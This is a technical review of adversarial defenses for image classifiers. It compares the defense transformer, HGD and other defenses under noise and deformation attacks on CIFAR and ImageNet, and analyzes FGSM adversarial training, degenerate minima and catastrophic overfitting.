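| Cropping ensemble | 86.31 | 42.08 | 44.04 | 72.89 | 50.08 | 32.56 | 0.46 | 6.47 | 5.12 |
| Mixup inference | 81.47 | 64.94 | 74.23 | 79.51 | 66.31 | 42.38 | 16.58 | 28.40 | 25.89 |
| Feature denoising | 82.32 | 80.06 | 79.90 | 82.00 | 80.56 | 78.68 | 79.13 | 80.48 | 80.77 |
| BaRT | 81.48 | 81.34 | 81.21 | 82.27 | 81.01 | 79.53 | 82.15 | 83.35 | 82.91 |
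| HGD | 93.23 | 44.71 | 82.57 | 90.21 | 90.21 | 90.24 | 87.79 | 89.27 | 90.51 |
| Defense transformer | 90.41 | 85.59 | 86.94 | 90.54 | 90.44 | 92.34 | 89.97 | 91.06 | 90.59 |

The protocol was designed to reveal failures like HGD's under stAdv. HGD, a denoiser, handles six versions of noise almost perfectly but mislabels more than half of the images after stAdv smoothly deforms them. The defense transformer loses only about five points from its clean accuracy under the same attack.

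HGD does much better under ADef, though, which also deforms pictures. One likely reason is that ADef stops soon after the label changes, leaving the picture just across the boundary, where almost any disturbance can change the label back. DeepFool works the same way, and the table shows that its pictures are fragile. Under a random transformation, accuracy on DeepFool pictures was 37.10%, the same as on clean pictures. Mixup inference kept 79.51% under DeepFool and 74.23% under ADef, but only 25.89% under PGD-100. ADef also differs less from the training attacks than its label suggests, since it takes its procedure from DeepFool, which was in the training set.

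Two of the rival defenses, feature denoising and BaRT, lose at most four points of accuracy under any attack, including deformations, but their accuracy on clean pictures is about 11 or 12 points below that of the undefended network. Both methods retrain the classifier, so an attack computed on the ordinary ResNet-56 targets a network they no longer use. Mądry's defended network had the same advantage against attacks computed on an ordinary copy. HGD and the defense transformer keep the attacked classifier and have to repair each picture before classifying it. The same attacked pictures were therefore a harder test for these two defenses than for feature denoising and BaRT.

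Running an oblivious attack for longer does not make it more effective against a defended system. HGD scored 89.27% under ten steps of PGD and 90.51% under a hundred. This is unsurprising because the extra steps fit the attack more closely to the undefended network. In an ordinary white-box test, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to suspect a faulty attack whenever more iterations do worse. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured how often pictures that fooled one ImageNet network also fooled a second copy trained separately. At a budget of 16/255, the rate was 56% for FGSM, 46% for its iterative version, and 13% for an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class, even though that last attack fooled the first network more than 99% of the time.

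### Four ways to rank the same table

The defense transformer ranks first in every attack column, so it ranks first under any summary of the table. The order of the other defenses depends on how one summarizes the results.

| Defense | Mean of all eight attacks | Mean without I-FGSM and PGD-10 | Noise and deformation weighted equally | Lowest column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense transformer | 89.7 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 85.6 |
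| HGD | 83.2 | 81.4 | 76.7 | 44.7 |
| BaRT | 81.7 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 79.5 |
| Feature denoising | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 78.7 |

HGD has a higher unweighted average than BaRT and feature denoising, but its lowest score on any attack is about 35 points below theirs. HGD leads on average because six of the eight attacks are noise attacks, and three of those six (I-FGSM and PGD at two step counts) are nearly identical. Dropping I-FGSM and PGD-10 leaves HGD and BaRT tied, and weighting the two attack families equally puts HGD last of the four defenses.

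The same reversal appears on CIFAR-100. HGD has a higher average over the eight attacks (53.7%) than BaRT and feature denoising (both 49.6%), but its lowest score is 25.94%, under stAdv, while their lowest scores are 47.08% and 47.92%, respectively. HGD's score also fell from 70.48% on clean pictures to 46.61% under I-FGSM, even though it had trained on that noise. The defense transformer scored 63.49% under I-FGSM and 59.01% under stAdv.

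Clean accuracy also matters when choosing a defense, since most pictures in ordinary use are not attacked. HGD is 2.8 points more accurate than the defense transformer on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. If stAdv were the only attack, the defense transformer would label more pictures correctly overall once about 6.5% of them were attacked. If PGD-100 were the only attack, that share would have to reach about 97%.

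Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, objects to both of the usual ways of reading such tables. A long row of good scores does not show that a defense is strong, because an attacker will pick whichever attack works. The lowest accuracy in the row is a better measure, but it can still greatly overstate the defense's strength. Suppose there are n pictures and n attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on only one picture, a different one each time. Each attack then has an error rate of only 1/n, but an attacker who tries all n attacks on each picture succeeds every time. Goodfellow therefore recommends measuring the worst case for each picture, as Carlini's group does.

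Li's table gives totals for each attack, not results for each picture, so it gives only a range for this worst-case accuracy. The defense transformer's errors under the eight attacks add up to 82.5% of the test set. Its worst-case accuracy would be 17.5% if no picture appeared twice among those errors, and 85.6% if the errors overlapped as much as possible. The same calculation gives a range of 0% to 44.7% for HGD and 0% to 79.5% for BaRT. The overlap is probably large, because a picture that a defense gets wrong when clean will usually stay wrong under attack, but the table does not show this.

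Random defenses complicate the calculation. If BaRT labelled a picture correctly 80% of the time, it would be right on all of eight independent tries only 17% of the time, even if the attacks had no effect. Goodfellow suggests choosing the attack that works best on average over repeated runs.

Goodfellow's rule also assumes that the attacker can try several attacks and keep the best one. An oblivious attacker cannot check which picture fooled the defended system, so they would have to choose one attack in advance. The lowest column is arguably the better summary for this attacker, although a real attacker with even limited access could do more.

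### Attacked pictures that score better than clean ones

The defense transformer labelled FGSM pictures more accurately than clean ones, so the attack apparently made the pictures easier to classify. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 92.34% under FGSM and 90.41% on clean pictures. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 75.54% under FGSM and 67.22% on clean pictures, while the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean pictures was 71.08%.

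Li and colleagues suggest that some clean pictures the classifier gets wrong resemble FGSM pictures, and that their method moves these back among the clean pictures of the correct class. This explanation does not fit the clean scores well. If it were right, the defense should correct these pictures and accuracy on clean pictures should rise, but on CIFAR-100 it fell by almost four points.

Label leaking is another possible explanation, though Li's group did not test it. FGSM normally uses the correct label to compute its gradient. The noise is a simple, predictable function of the picture and that label, so a network can learn during training to recover the label from the noise. Kurakin and colleagues discovered the effect when they trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM and tested it on FGSM. It scored 76.6% on clean pictures and between 86.2% and 88.7% on attacked ones, depending on the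 budget. When they trained and tested with a one-step attack that aims at the least likely class, and so never uses the correct label, the scores were 77.3% on clean pictures and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones.

Kurakin and colleagues say a label has leaked on a picture if the classifier gets the attacked picture right when the attack used the correct label, and wrong when it did not. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, which they attributed to the more varied and less predictable output of those attacks.

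The CIFAR-100 results match this description fairly well. The defense transformer scored 8.3 points higher on FGSM pictures than on clean ones, but only 0.1 points higher under PGD-10 and slightly lower under I-FGSM and PGD-100. It was trained on FGSM pictures with their correct labels, which could teach a network to read the pattern. HGD's class-label version was also trained on correct labels, and it scored slightly above its clean accuracy in one of the four attacked settings that Liao and colleagues tested.

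Some indirect evidence also suggests that Li's attacks used correct labels. The undefended ResNet-56 gets 6.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures wrong. An attack that pushed each picture away from the network's current answer would have moved some of these into the right class, so accuracy would have stayed above zero. Accuracy was exactly 0.00% under I-FGSM and PGD, and 5.08% under DeepFool, which normally starts from the network's own answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because an attack program could also reach zero by leaving pictures alone once the network gets them wrong.

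Label leaking probably does not explain every case. BaRT scored 83.35% under PGD-10 and 81.48% on clean pictures, even though PGD is iterative and the original BaRT trains on random alterations, not attacks. Gaps of a point or two may have another cause, such as BaRT's randomness. The eight-point gap under FGSM does need explaining, and a simple test is to compute the attack with the network's own prediction in place of the correct label, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend. If the defense transformer's accuracy then fell from 75.54% to below its clean accuracy, label leaking would be the likely cause.

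The defense transformer would still rank first on CIFAR-10 without the FGSM column, because it leads in the other seven. But an inflated FGSM score can distort the averages and is a reason not to treat 92.34% as a measure of robustness.

### The gap nearly closes on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues compared only HGD and the defense transformer, with three classifiers and two attacks. Accuracy is again in percent.

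| Classifier | Defense | Clean | stAdv | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | HGD | 73.58 | 59.45 | 73.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Defense transformer | 73.59 | 61.15 | 74.71 |
| ResNet-101 | HGD | 74.59 | 60.33 | 74.26 |
| ResNet-101 | Defense transformer | 75.37 | 60.91 | 74.32 |
| DenseNet-161 | HGD | 74.81 | 59.77 | 74.53 |
| DenseNet-161 | Defense transformer | 74.94 | 61.17 | 74.82 |

The defense transformer wins every comparison, as the paper says, but its lead under stAdv falls from 40.88 points on CIFAR-10 to 1.70, 0.58 and 1.40 points on ImageNet. The lead shrank because HGD lost less accuracy on ImageNet and the defense transformer lost more. Under stAdv, HGD's drop from its clean accuracy went from 48.5 points on CIFAR-10 to 14.1 on ImageNet with ResNet-50, while the defense transformer's went from 4.8 to 12.4.

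At least three things changed between the two experiments. The first is the training set, which contained only FGSM examples on ImageNet. DeepFool and CW look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so they produce images very close to the decision boundary. The defense transformer may need such examples to learn corrections that also work on deformed images. That could explain why the transformer's losses grew, but not why HGD improved.

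The classifiers and the pictures also changed. One pixel is about 3% of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture but less than 0.5% of the width of a typical ImageNet crop, so a displacement of the same number of pixels distorts the shapes in an ImageNet picture much less.

Finally, the attack may have been weaker. The stAdv attack has no fixed budget, and its effect depends on how heavily it penalizes roughness and how long the optimizer runs. Cinà and colleagues list inconsistent attack implementations and unequal computing budgets among the main obstacles to comparing robustness results.

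An undefended row would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the ImageNet table has none. If stAdv had left the undefended ResNet-50 at 58% accuracy, scores of 59% and 61% would mean that neither defense did much. If it had left the network near zero, as it did on CIFAR-10, the same scores would mean that both defenses worked on most of the pictures. Without that row, we can't tell how well training on FGSM carries over to deformations. The PGD-100 scores are also ambiguous. Each is within about one point of the clean score, which could mean that the defense is excellent or that almost any change to the picture defeats the attack.

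For these reasons, the ImageNet experiment only weakly supports the claim that the defense transformer handles unseen deformations better. It does show that denoisers trained on noise do not always collapse as HGD did on CIFAR-10.

### More attacks and another network

Li's group also tried three attacks from outside both training and the main test. All were on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56.

| Attack | What it does | HGD | Defense transformer |
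|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attack | Applies one function to the picture's values, for example to shift its colours | 9.00 | 63.50 |
| Expectation over transformation (EOT) | Looks for changes that keep working after random transformations | 20.72 | 50.71 |
| One-pixel attack | Changes a single pixel | 53.59 | 64.83 |

These results make the distinction between noise and deformation seem less important. By Li's definition, EOT and the one-pixel attack are linear because they add a perturbation to the clean picture. HGD was trained on linear attacks but lost most of its accuracy under EOT. A large change to one pixel is very different from a faint change to every pixel, so the size and pattern of the noise seem to matter as much as whether the attack adds noise.

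A defense that moves pixels might have an unfair advantage when the withheld attacks also move pixels. The functional attack changes colours without moving pixels, and the defense transformer still beat HGD by more than 54 points against it, so its lead doesn't come only from a match between the defense and the test. EOT, which is designed to survive the kind of transformations the defense applies, gave the defense transformer its lowest score of the three.

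On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues also increased the perturbation budget of PGD-10 step by step. The defense transformer outperformed HGD throughout, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Li and colleagues suggest that large perturbations fall outside the range of noise that HGD has learned to remove.

In another experiment, they trained the two defenses on attacks computed on ResNet-56 and tested them on attacks computed on VGG-16-BN, which has a different architecture. HGD's accuracy fell from 90.24% to 65.06% under FGSM and from 82.57% to 38.56% under ADef. The defense transformer's accuracy fell from 92.34% to 76.74% under FGSM and from 86.94% to 75.56% under ADef. Under stAdv, where HGD had been weakest, HGD scored 31.62% and the defense transformer scored 80.64%.

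HGD's losses here are surprising because Liao and colleagues had found that it transferred between ImageNet networks with hardly any loss. The training sets may explain the difference. Liao's team computed training attacks on three networks, separately and together, while Li's team used only one network. A denoiser trained on attacks from a single network can learn that network's noise patterns. If that happened here, part of HGD's weakness in this test comes from using one source network rather than from the choice between noise and deformation.

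Neither method is secure in the ordinary sense, because PGD-100 reduced the accuracy of both to close to zero on CIFAR-100 when the attacker had the defenses' parameters.

### Whether the rule was fair

Li's protocol removes an obvious advantage by giving both defenses the same exposure to attacks in training. If the defense transformer had trained on stAdv and HGD had not, a higher score under stAdv would have meant little. Since both trained on the same noise, the difference in the stAdv column must come from something else about the two methods. Withholding the deformations also agrees with the advice of Carlini and colleagues that researchers who test a general-purpose defense with rotations, everyday image corruptions or random noise should not train on them, because that would defeat the purpose of the tests.

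The reason Li's group gave for this rule is weak. They left out deformations because they judged them unsuitable for HGD, but HGD's loss doesn't require the attack to add noise. The loss compares the classifier's outputs for a clean picture and a repaired one, however the picture was altered in between. HGD repairs a picture by correcting every pixel value, and in principle this can undo a deformation too, because a deformed picture differs from the original by some amount at each pixel. Whether a U-Net could learn to predict those amounts is a practical question.

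Liao and colleagues saw HGD as more than a noise remover, and wrote that it could "be seen as an anti-adversarial transformer" that makes pictures easier to classify. Restricting HGD's training to noise also rules out the improvement they had proposed, training on a wider set of attacks. HGD scored 44.71% under stAdv after training on noise, but that score doesn't show how it would do after training on stAdv.

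Equal exposure is also meaningless for some of the rival defenses. Random transformations, cropping ensembles and mixup inference do not learn from attacks, including noise. Their low scores under PGD are a fair measure of what they can do, but do not show that they generalize worse from noise to deformation. The cropping ensemble did much better under both deformation attacks than under PGD.

Li's table includes the cropping ensemble from *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, but neither of the two other methods that Guo singles out there as very effective on ImageNet. One is total variance minimization, which rebuilds a smoother picture from a sample of its pixels, and the other is image quilting, which reassembles the picture from patches of clean ones. Both worked best when the classifier had also trained on altered pictures. Because the table omits them, its result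 for cropping is not enough to judge the whole approach.

The protocol is best suited to comparing HGD with the defense transformer. Both put a trained U-Net in front of the same frozen classifier, and both were trained on the same noise and tested on the same attacked pictures. They still differ in two ways. HGD corrects pixel values, while the defense transformer moves the picture. HGD also learns from the classifier's outputs by default, while the defense transformer learns from correct labels. Training HGD on labels, as Liao's group did for their third version, would have shown how much of the 41-point gap on CIFAR-10 comes from moving the picture instead of correcting its pixel values.

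## Adversarial training with FGSM alone

For their ImageNet test, Li and colleagues trained two cleaning networks on FGSM alone, the noise attack that needs the least compute. Other researchers have trained classifiers on FGSM alone for the same reason, but this can fail completely. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on plain FGSM may label 85% of clean pictures correctly and none under PGD, although both attacks have the same noise budget. Newer single-step methods, which use one gradient step per attack, usually avoid this failure on CIFAR-10, and the best come within about half a point of PGD training. They still fail on some datasets and in some runs.

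### The cost of each attack step

Adversarial training computes new attacks for every batch of pictures. Each attack step takes one round of backpropagation, which computes the gradient, as does updating the weights. Ordinary training therefore takes one round per batch, FGSM training takes two, and seven-step PGD training takes eight. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed both kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. One epoch (a pass through the training set) took 25 seconds with FGSM and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD, close to the expected ratio of four.

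This amount of computation limited what researchers could try on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines for one-step training in 2016. Although they attacked only half of the pictures in each batch, using ten attack steps instead of one would have quadrupled the computation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training at that scale, which ran on 53 parallel workers.

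### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin's group trained an Inception v3 classifier on the one-step attack that aims at the least likely class, which avoids label leaking. They varied the budget at random up to 16/255, because networks trained with a fixed budget had resisted only changes of that exact size.

The table gives accuracy in percent. On clean pictures, the ordinary network scored 78.4% and the adversarially trained one 77.6%.

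| Test attack | Network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Ordinary | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| One step, least likely class | Trained | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative, least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterative, least likely class | Trained | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| I-FGSM | Ordinary | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
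| I-FGSM | Trained | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

The network was almost as accurate against the attack used in training as on clean images. It had almost no robustness to the iterative version of that attack, and under I-FGSM it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network. Training on iterative attacks took a lot of computation and lowered clean accuracy without making the network robust. The researchers suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

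They still expected their network to resist attackers who had no access to it, because iterative attacks computed on one network often fail on another. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this expectation was too optimistic and explained why one-step training had gone wrong.

### The degenerate minimum

The aim of adversarial training is to lower the loss under the worst change within the budget:

max L(x + δ), over all δ with values between −ε and +ε

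Finding that maximum is expensive, so FGSM training lowers a substitute, the loss at the one point that FGSM picks:

L(x + ε · sign(g))

This substitute can become small in two ways. The first is that the classifier is robust, so no change within the budget raises the loss much. The second is that the gradient g at the clean picture points the wrong way, so FGSM picks a harmless change even though harmful ones remain. Tramèr's group calls this second outcome a degenerate minimum. The training loss is equally low in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor the first.

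An invented example with a single pixel value shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on the clean picture, 0.1 if the value falls by 8/255 and 3 if it rises by 8/255. If the slope at the clean picture is positive, FGSM raises the value, which gives a loss of 3 for training to reduce. But training can also make the loss dip slightly just above the clean value before climbing to 3. The slope at the clean picture is then negative, so FGSM lowers the value, which gives a loss of 0.1. Because this loss is already low, training does not correct the loss of 3 that an attacker can still get by raising the value.

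Several measurements on Kurakin's network fit this account. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on Kurakin's network. The similarity between the directions of the two attacks' changes (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply gone flat.

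One-step attacks computed on Kurakin's network were also weak against other networks. They left an undefended Inception v4 with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 60.8% when the same attack was computed on an ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore weakened the one-step attacks computed on the network, besides making the network more resistant to them. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system does well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

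An attack computed on the target network normally lowers its accuracy more than one computed on another network. The opposite happened with Kurakin's network. With a budget of 16/256, its accuracy was 73.4% under a one-step attack computed on the network itself and 63.7% under the same attack computed on Inception v4. Such a reversal is a warning sign of gradient masking.

Tramèr's group also designed an attack that avoids the curved region around the clean image. It first moves every pixel value up or down at random by half the budget, then computes the gradient there and uses the other half for a step along its sign. With only one gradient computation, this attack lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%. An ordinary two-step attack left accuracy at 41.7%, so the gradient at the clean image helped the attacker less than a random move did.

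### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate minimum exists because the network being trained also determines the attack. Ensemble adversarial training reduces this dependence by computing some of the attacks on other networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained can't weaken those attacks by curving its own loss surface. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues chose at random between the current network and two or three pretrained ones, and replaced half of the images with one-step attacks computed on the chosen network.

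The table gives accuracy in percent with a budget of 16/256. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of 20 attacks computed on networks not used in training.

| Network | Training | Clean | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.0 | 30.4 | 48.8 |
| Inception v3 | One-step | 78.0 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 76.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
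| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 75.8 | 56.7 | 66.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 80.4 | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | One-step | 80.2 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble | 79.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

One-step training gives both architectures better protection against one-step attacks on the network itself, but ensemble training gives better protection against transferred attacks. Adding a third fixed network to the Inception v3 ensemble gained only 0.6 points on transferred attacks. Tramèr's group concluded that separating the attacks from the network being trained mattered more than increasing their variety.

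The remedy does not work against white-box attacks. The ensemble-trained Inception v3 did about as badly as Kurakin's network under iterative attacks and the new random-start attack. Its resistance to transferred attacks made it a strong rival to HGD in Liao's oblivious tests, but that resistance is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who has the weights.

### A random starting point

If a random move helps the attacker escape the curved region, it might also help in training. Tramèr and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their network scored above 90% under the random-start attack it had trained on, but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

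Wong and colleagues made random starts work by changing the starting point and the step size. In Tramèr's version, each pixel value moves by half the budget ε in a random direction and then by half the budget along the gradient sign, so the total change is always −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong's version starts with a random change anywhere between −ε and +ε, takes a step of at least ε along the gradient sign, and clips the total change to the budget, so the training images also include changes of intermediate size. Over ten runs on MNIST, the average robust accuracy rose from 34.6% to 86.2%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 36 percentage points to less than one.

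On CIFAR-10, Wong's group tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts, at a budget of 8/255. All the networks in this table used the same techniques for faster training.

| Training attack | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
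| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

The row for a step of 16/255 supports the idea that the size of the changes matters. A step that long takes every value to or past the edge of the budget, wherever it started, so after clipping every change is either −8/255 or +8/255. The random start then has little effect, and PGD accuracy returns to zero.

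Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training, but the table shows a gap of 4.6 points. Their claim fits the 45.8% that Mądry's group had reported for an older network under a weaker test. Most of the speed gain came from changes other than FGSM. Mądry's original training code took 83 hours on Wong's hardware. With a better learning-rate schedule, lower-precision arithmetic and a different network, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes and FGSM training reached it in 6.3.

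On ImageNet, FGSM training with a random start took 12 hours on one machine with four graphics cards. At a budget of 2/255, the classifier scored 60.9% on clean pictures and 43.4% under PGD. At 4/255, a second classifier scored 55.5% and 30.2%. "Free" adversarial training, which saves time by using each round of backpropagation to update both the weights and the attack, took 52 hours. Its PGD accuracy was almost the same, at 43.3% and 31.1%, and its accuracy on clean pictures was three to five points higher.

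### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong's group found that in failed FGSM runs, the network first becomes fairly robust to PGD, then loses nearly all of that robustness within a few epochs, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. They called this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping plain FGSM training just before the collapse preserved 38.9% PGD accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

The collapse can be much faster than that. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero.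 But accuracy under a PGD attack of three small steps rose to 86%, so a weak iterative test can miss the collapse.

To find out why training does not recover, Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the PGD accuracy. This agrees with Tramèr's account of two solutions with equally low training loss. It also shows that the loss stays nearly constant along a path between them, so FGSM training hardly pushes the weights back once they have drifted.

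Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM changes of other sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although a network that resists a change should normally resist a smaller one in the same direction. They call this pattern epsilon overfitting, and it is close to what Kurakin's group saw on ImageNet when training with changes of one fixed size.

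Other recent papers describe the collapse in terms of what the network recognizes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that different classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the FGSM noise to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern that makes a network give a planted answer. That comparison resembles label leaking and would help explain why FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy after a collapse. These accounts don't contradict the weight-drift explanation, and more than one may be right.

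### Local linearity regularization

FGSM fails as a training attack when the loss curves sharply, so one response is to penalize the curvature directly. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss departs from the straight line that the gradient predicts:

γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|, over all δ within the budget

Here g·δ is the predicted change in the loss, the sum from the derivation of FGSM. On CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 for models trained on PGD with one or two steps, and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. Accuracy under a strong attack was 0.0% after training with one or two steps, 45.9% with four and 46.1% with sixteen.

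The change in the loss is the predicted part plus whatever the prediction misses, so for every change within the budget

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ

If both terms on the right are small, no attack within the budget can raise the loss much. Qin's group therefore trained networks to minimize

L(x) + λγ + μ|g·δ*|

where δ* is the change for which the straight line is most wrong, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. Finding δ* also takes gradient steps, but two were enough. With two steps, a version that used only the γ penalty kept 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ordinary two-step adversarial training had ended at zero.

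On ImageNet at 4/255, the full method with two steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for 30-step PGD training, and was 3.5 points more accurate on clean images. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. Qin and colleagues tested only the first 1,000 images, but a seven-point gap is too large to be explained by the small sample. At 16/255, the method needed ten steps and reached only 6.1% robust accuracy, about the same as PGD training.

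### How reliable single-step training is now

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained models with more than twenty methods, using the same architecture, schedule and data for every method on a given dataset. The table shows percent accuracy for a selection of these methods under AutoAttack (a fixed suite of four attacks) at 8/255, with the standard deviation over three runs after the ±. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

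| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 16.6 ± 0.5 | 14.9 ± 3.8 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 21.4 ± 2.2 | 16.3 ± 0.7 | 32 |
| ELLE | 32.5 ± 25.3 | 21.2 ± 2.4 | 18.8 ± 0.2 | 49 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 25.4 ± 0.1 | 17.9 ± 0.2 | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 14.4 ± 3.3 | 10.2 ± 0.4 | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 26.6 ± 0.1 | 19.9 ± 0.1 | 43 |
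| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 26.9 ± 0.2 | 19.8 ± 0.2 | 117 |

LIET, which removes label information from the training attack, essentially matches PGD training on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it takes just over a third as long. The other fast methods are less dependable. ELLE and GradAlign both encourage a more linear loss, but ELLE's scores on CIFAR-10 varied greatly between runs, and GradAlign took most of the time PGD training needs. NuAT, which penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but the worst in the table on the other two datasets.

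Pan and Yao also conclude that single-step methods can surpass PGD training, but the advantage is clearest over PGD training without weight averaging, which scored 44.3% on CIFAR-10. Their single-step methods used weight averaging, so the PGD version in the table, which also used it, is the fairer comparison.

Plain FGSM scores 37% here because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under ten-step PGD, and that checkpoint normally comes from before the collapse. On 100 classes of ImageNet, Teymourian and colleagues report that plain FGSM has 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack and only 16.0% on clean images. Their method, SORA, compares the gradients before and after the attack step, which training already computes, and shortens later steps when the two differ. SORA kept 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and N-FGSM, which uses a wider random start, kept 15.5%.

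The difference was much larger on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, where SORA kept 35.5% and N-FGSM only 1.9%. N-FGSM has done better on familiar data, scoring 47.8% on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Teymourian's group searched for better settings for the older methods but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best. A strong single-step method had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, it collapsed in none of four and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved, and Pan calculates that the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. The result is also sensitive to when the reset happens. On one run, a threshold of eight points gave 50.6%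 and a threshold of ten gave 7.9%. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. In addition, one run of the underlying method lost its robustness on test images while validation accuracy stayed high.

The better single-step methods are therefore a reasonable substitute for PGD training on CIFAR-10. On a new dataset, researchers need to check several runs with a strong multi-step attack before relying on these methods.

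### Classifiers and cleaning networks trained on FGSM

A classifier trained only on FGSM may or may not resist other noise attacks. Its PGD accuracy may be zero or above 45%, depending on the random start, the step size, the length of training and the run. A high FGSM score doesn't show that the classifier is robust to other attacks, because that score can rise while PGD accuracy collapses.

A defense described as trained with FGSM alone may also have had some exposure to PGD. Wong's early stopping, Pan and Yao's choice of checkpoint and Pan's resets all use PGD results, though no PGD images enter the training batches. If a comparison withholds certain attacks from training, using one of them to choose the weights arguably breaks the rule. At the least, every defense in the comparison should have the same access to those attack results.

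A cleaning network in front of a frozen classifier avoids the degenerate minimum if its training attacks come from that classifier alone, because its weights cannot change those attacks. Similarly, a network in ensemble training cannot weaken the attacks from the fixed networks. The cleaner may still learn the pattern of FGSM noise and fail on other patterns. Training it on one-step attacks computed through both networks, to prepare it for attacks on the whole system, could bring the degenerate minimum back, because the cleaner's weights would then affect the gradient.

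## The same defenses under attacks that take the defense into account

Li's CIFAR-10 table ranks defenses by how well they handle attacks on an undefended classifier. Other researchers have attacked most of the same defenses by computing the attack through the defense and the classifier together. HGD's accuracy fell to 0%, and Li and colleagues report that the accuracy of their own method, the defense transformer, fell to 0.03% under PGD-100. BaRT and feature denoising kept some robustness, though they ranked below the defense transformer in every attack column of the table.

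### Computing an attack through a defense

Suppose a defense T changes the picture before the classifier receives it. An oblivious attacker computes g(x), the gradient of the classifier's loss at the attacked picture x. But the classifier actually receives T(x), so by the chain rule the gradient that the attacker needs is

J(x)ᵀ · g(T(x))

Here g(T(x)) is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture, and J(x) is a table of how fast each number in the cleaned picture changes with each number in the original. If T is a neural network, the attacker can treat it as the first few layers of a longer network and compute this product with ordinary backpropagation.

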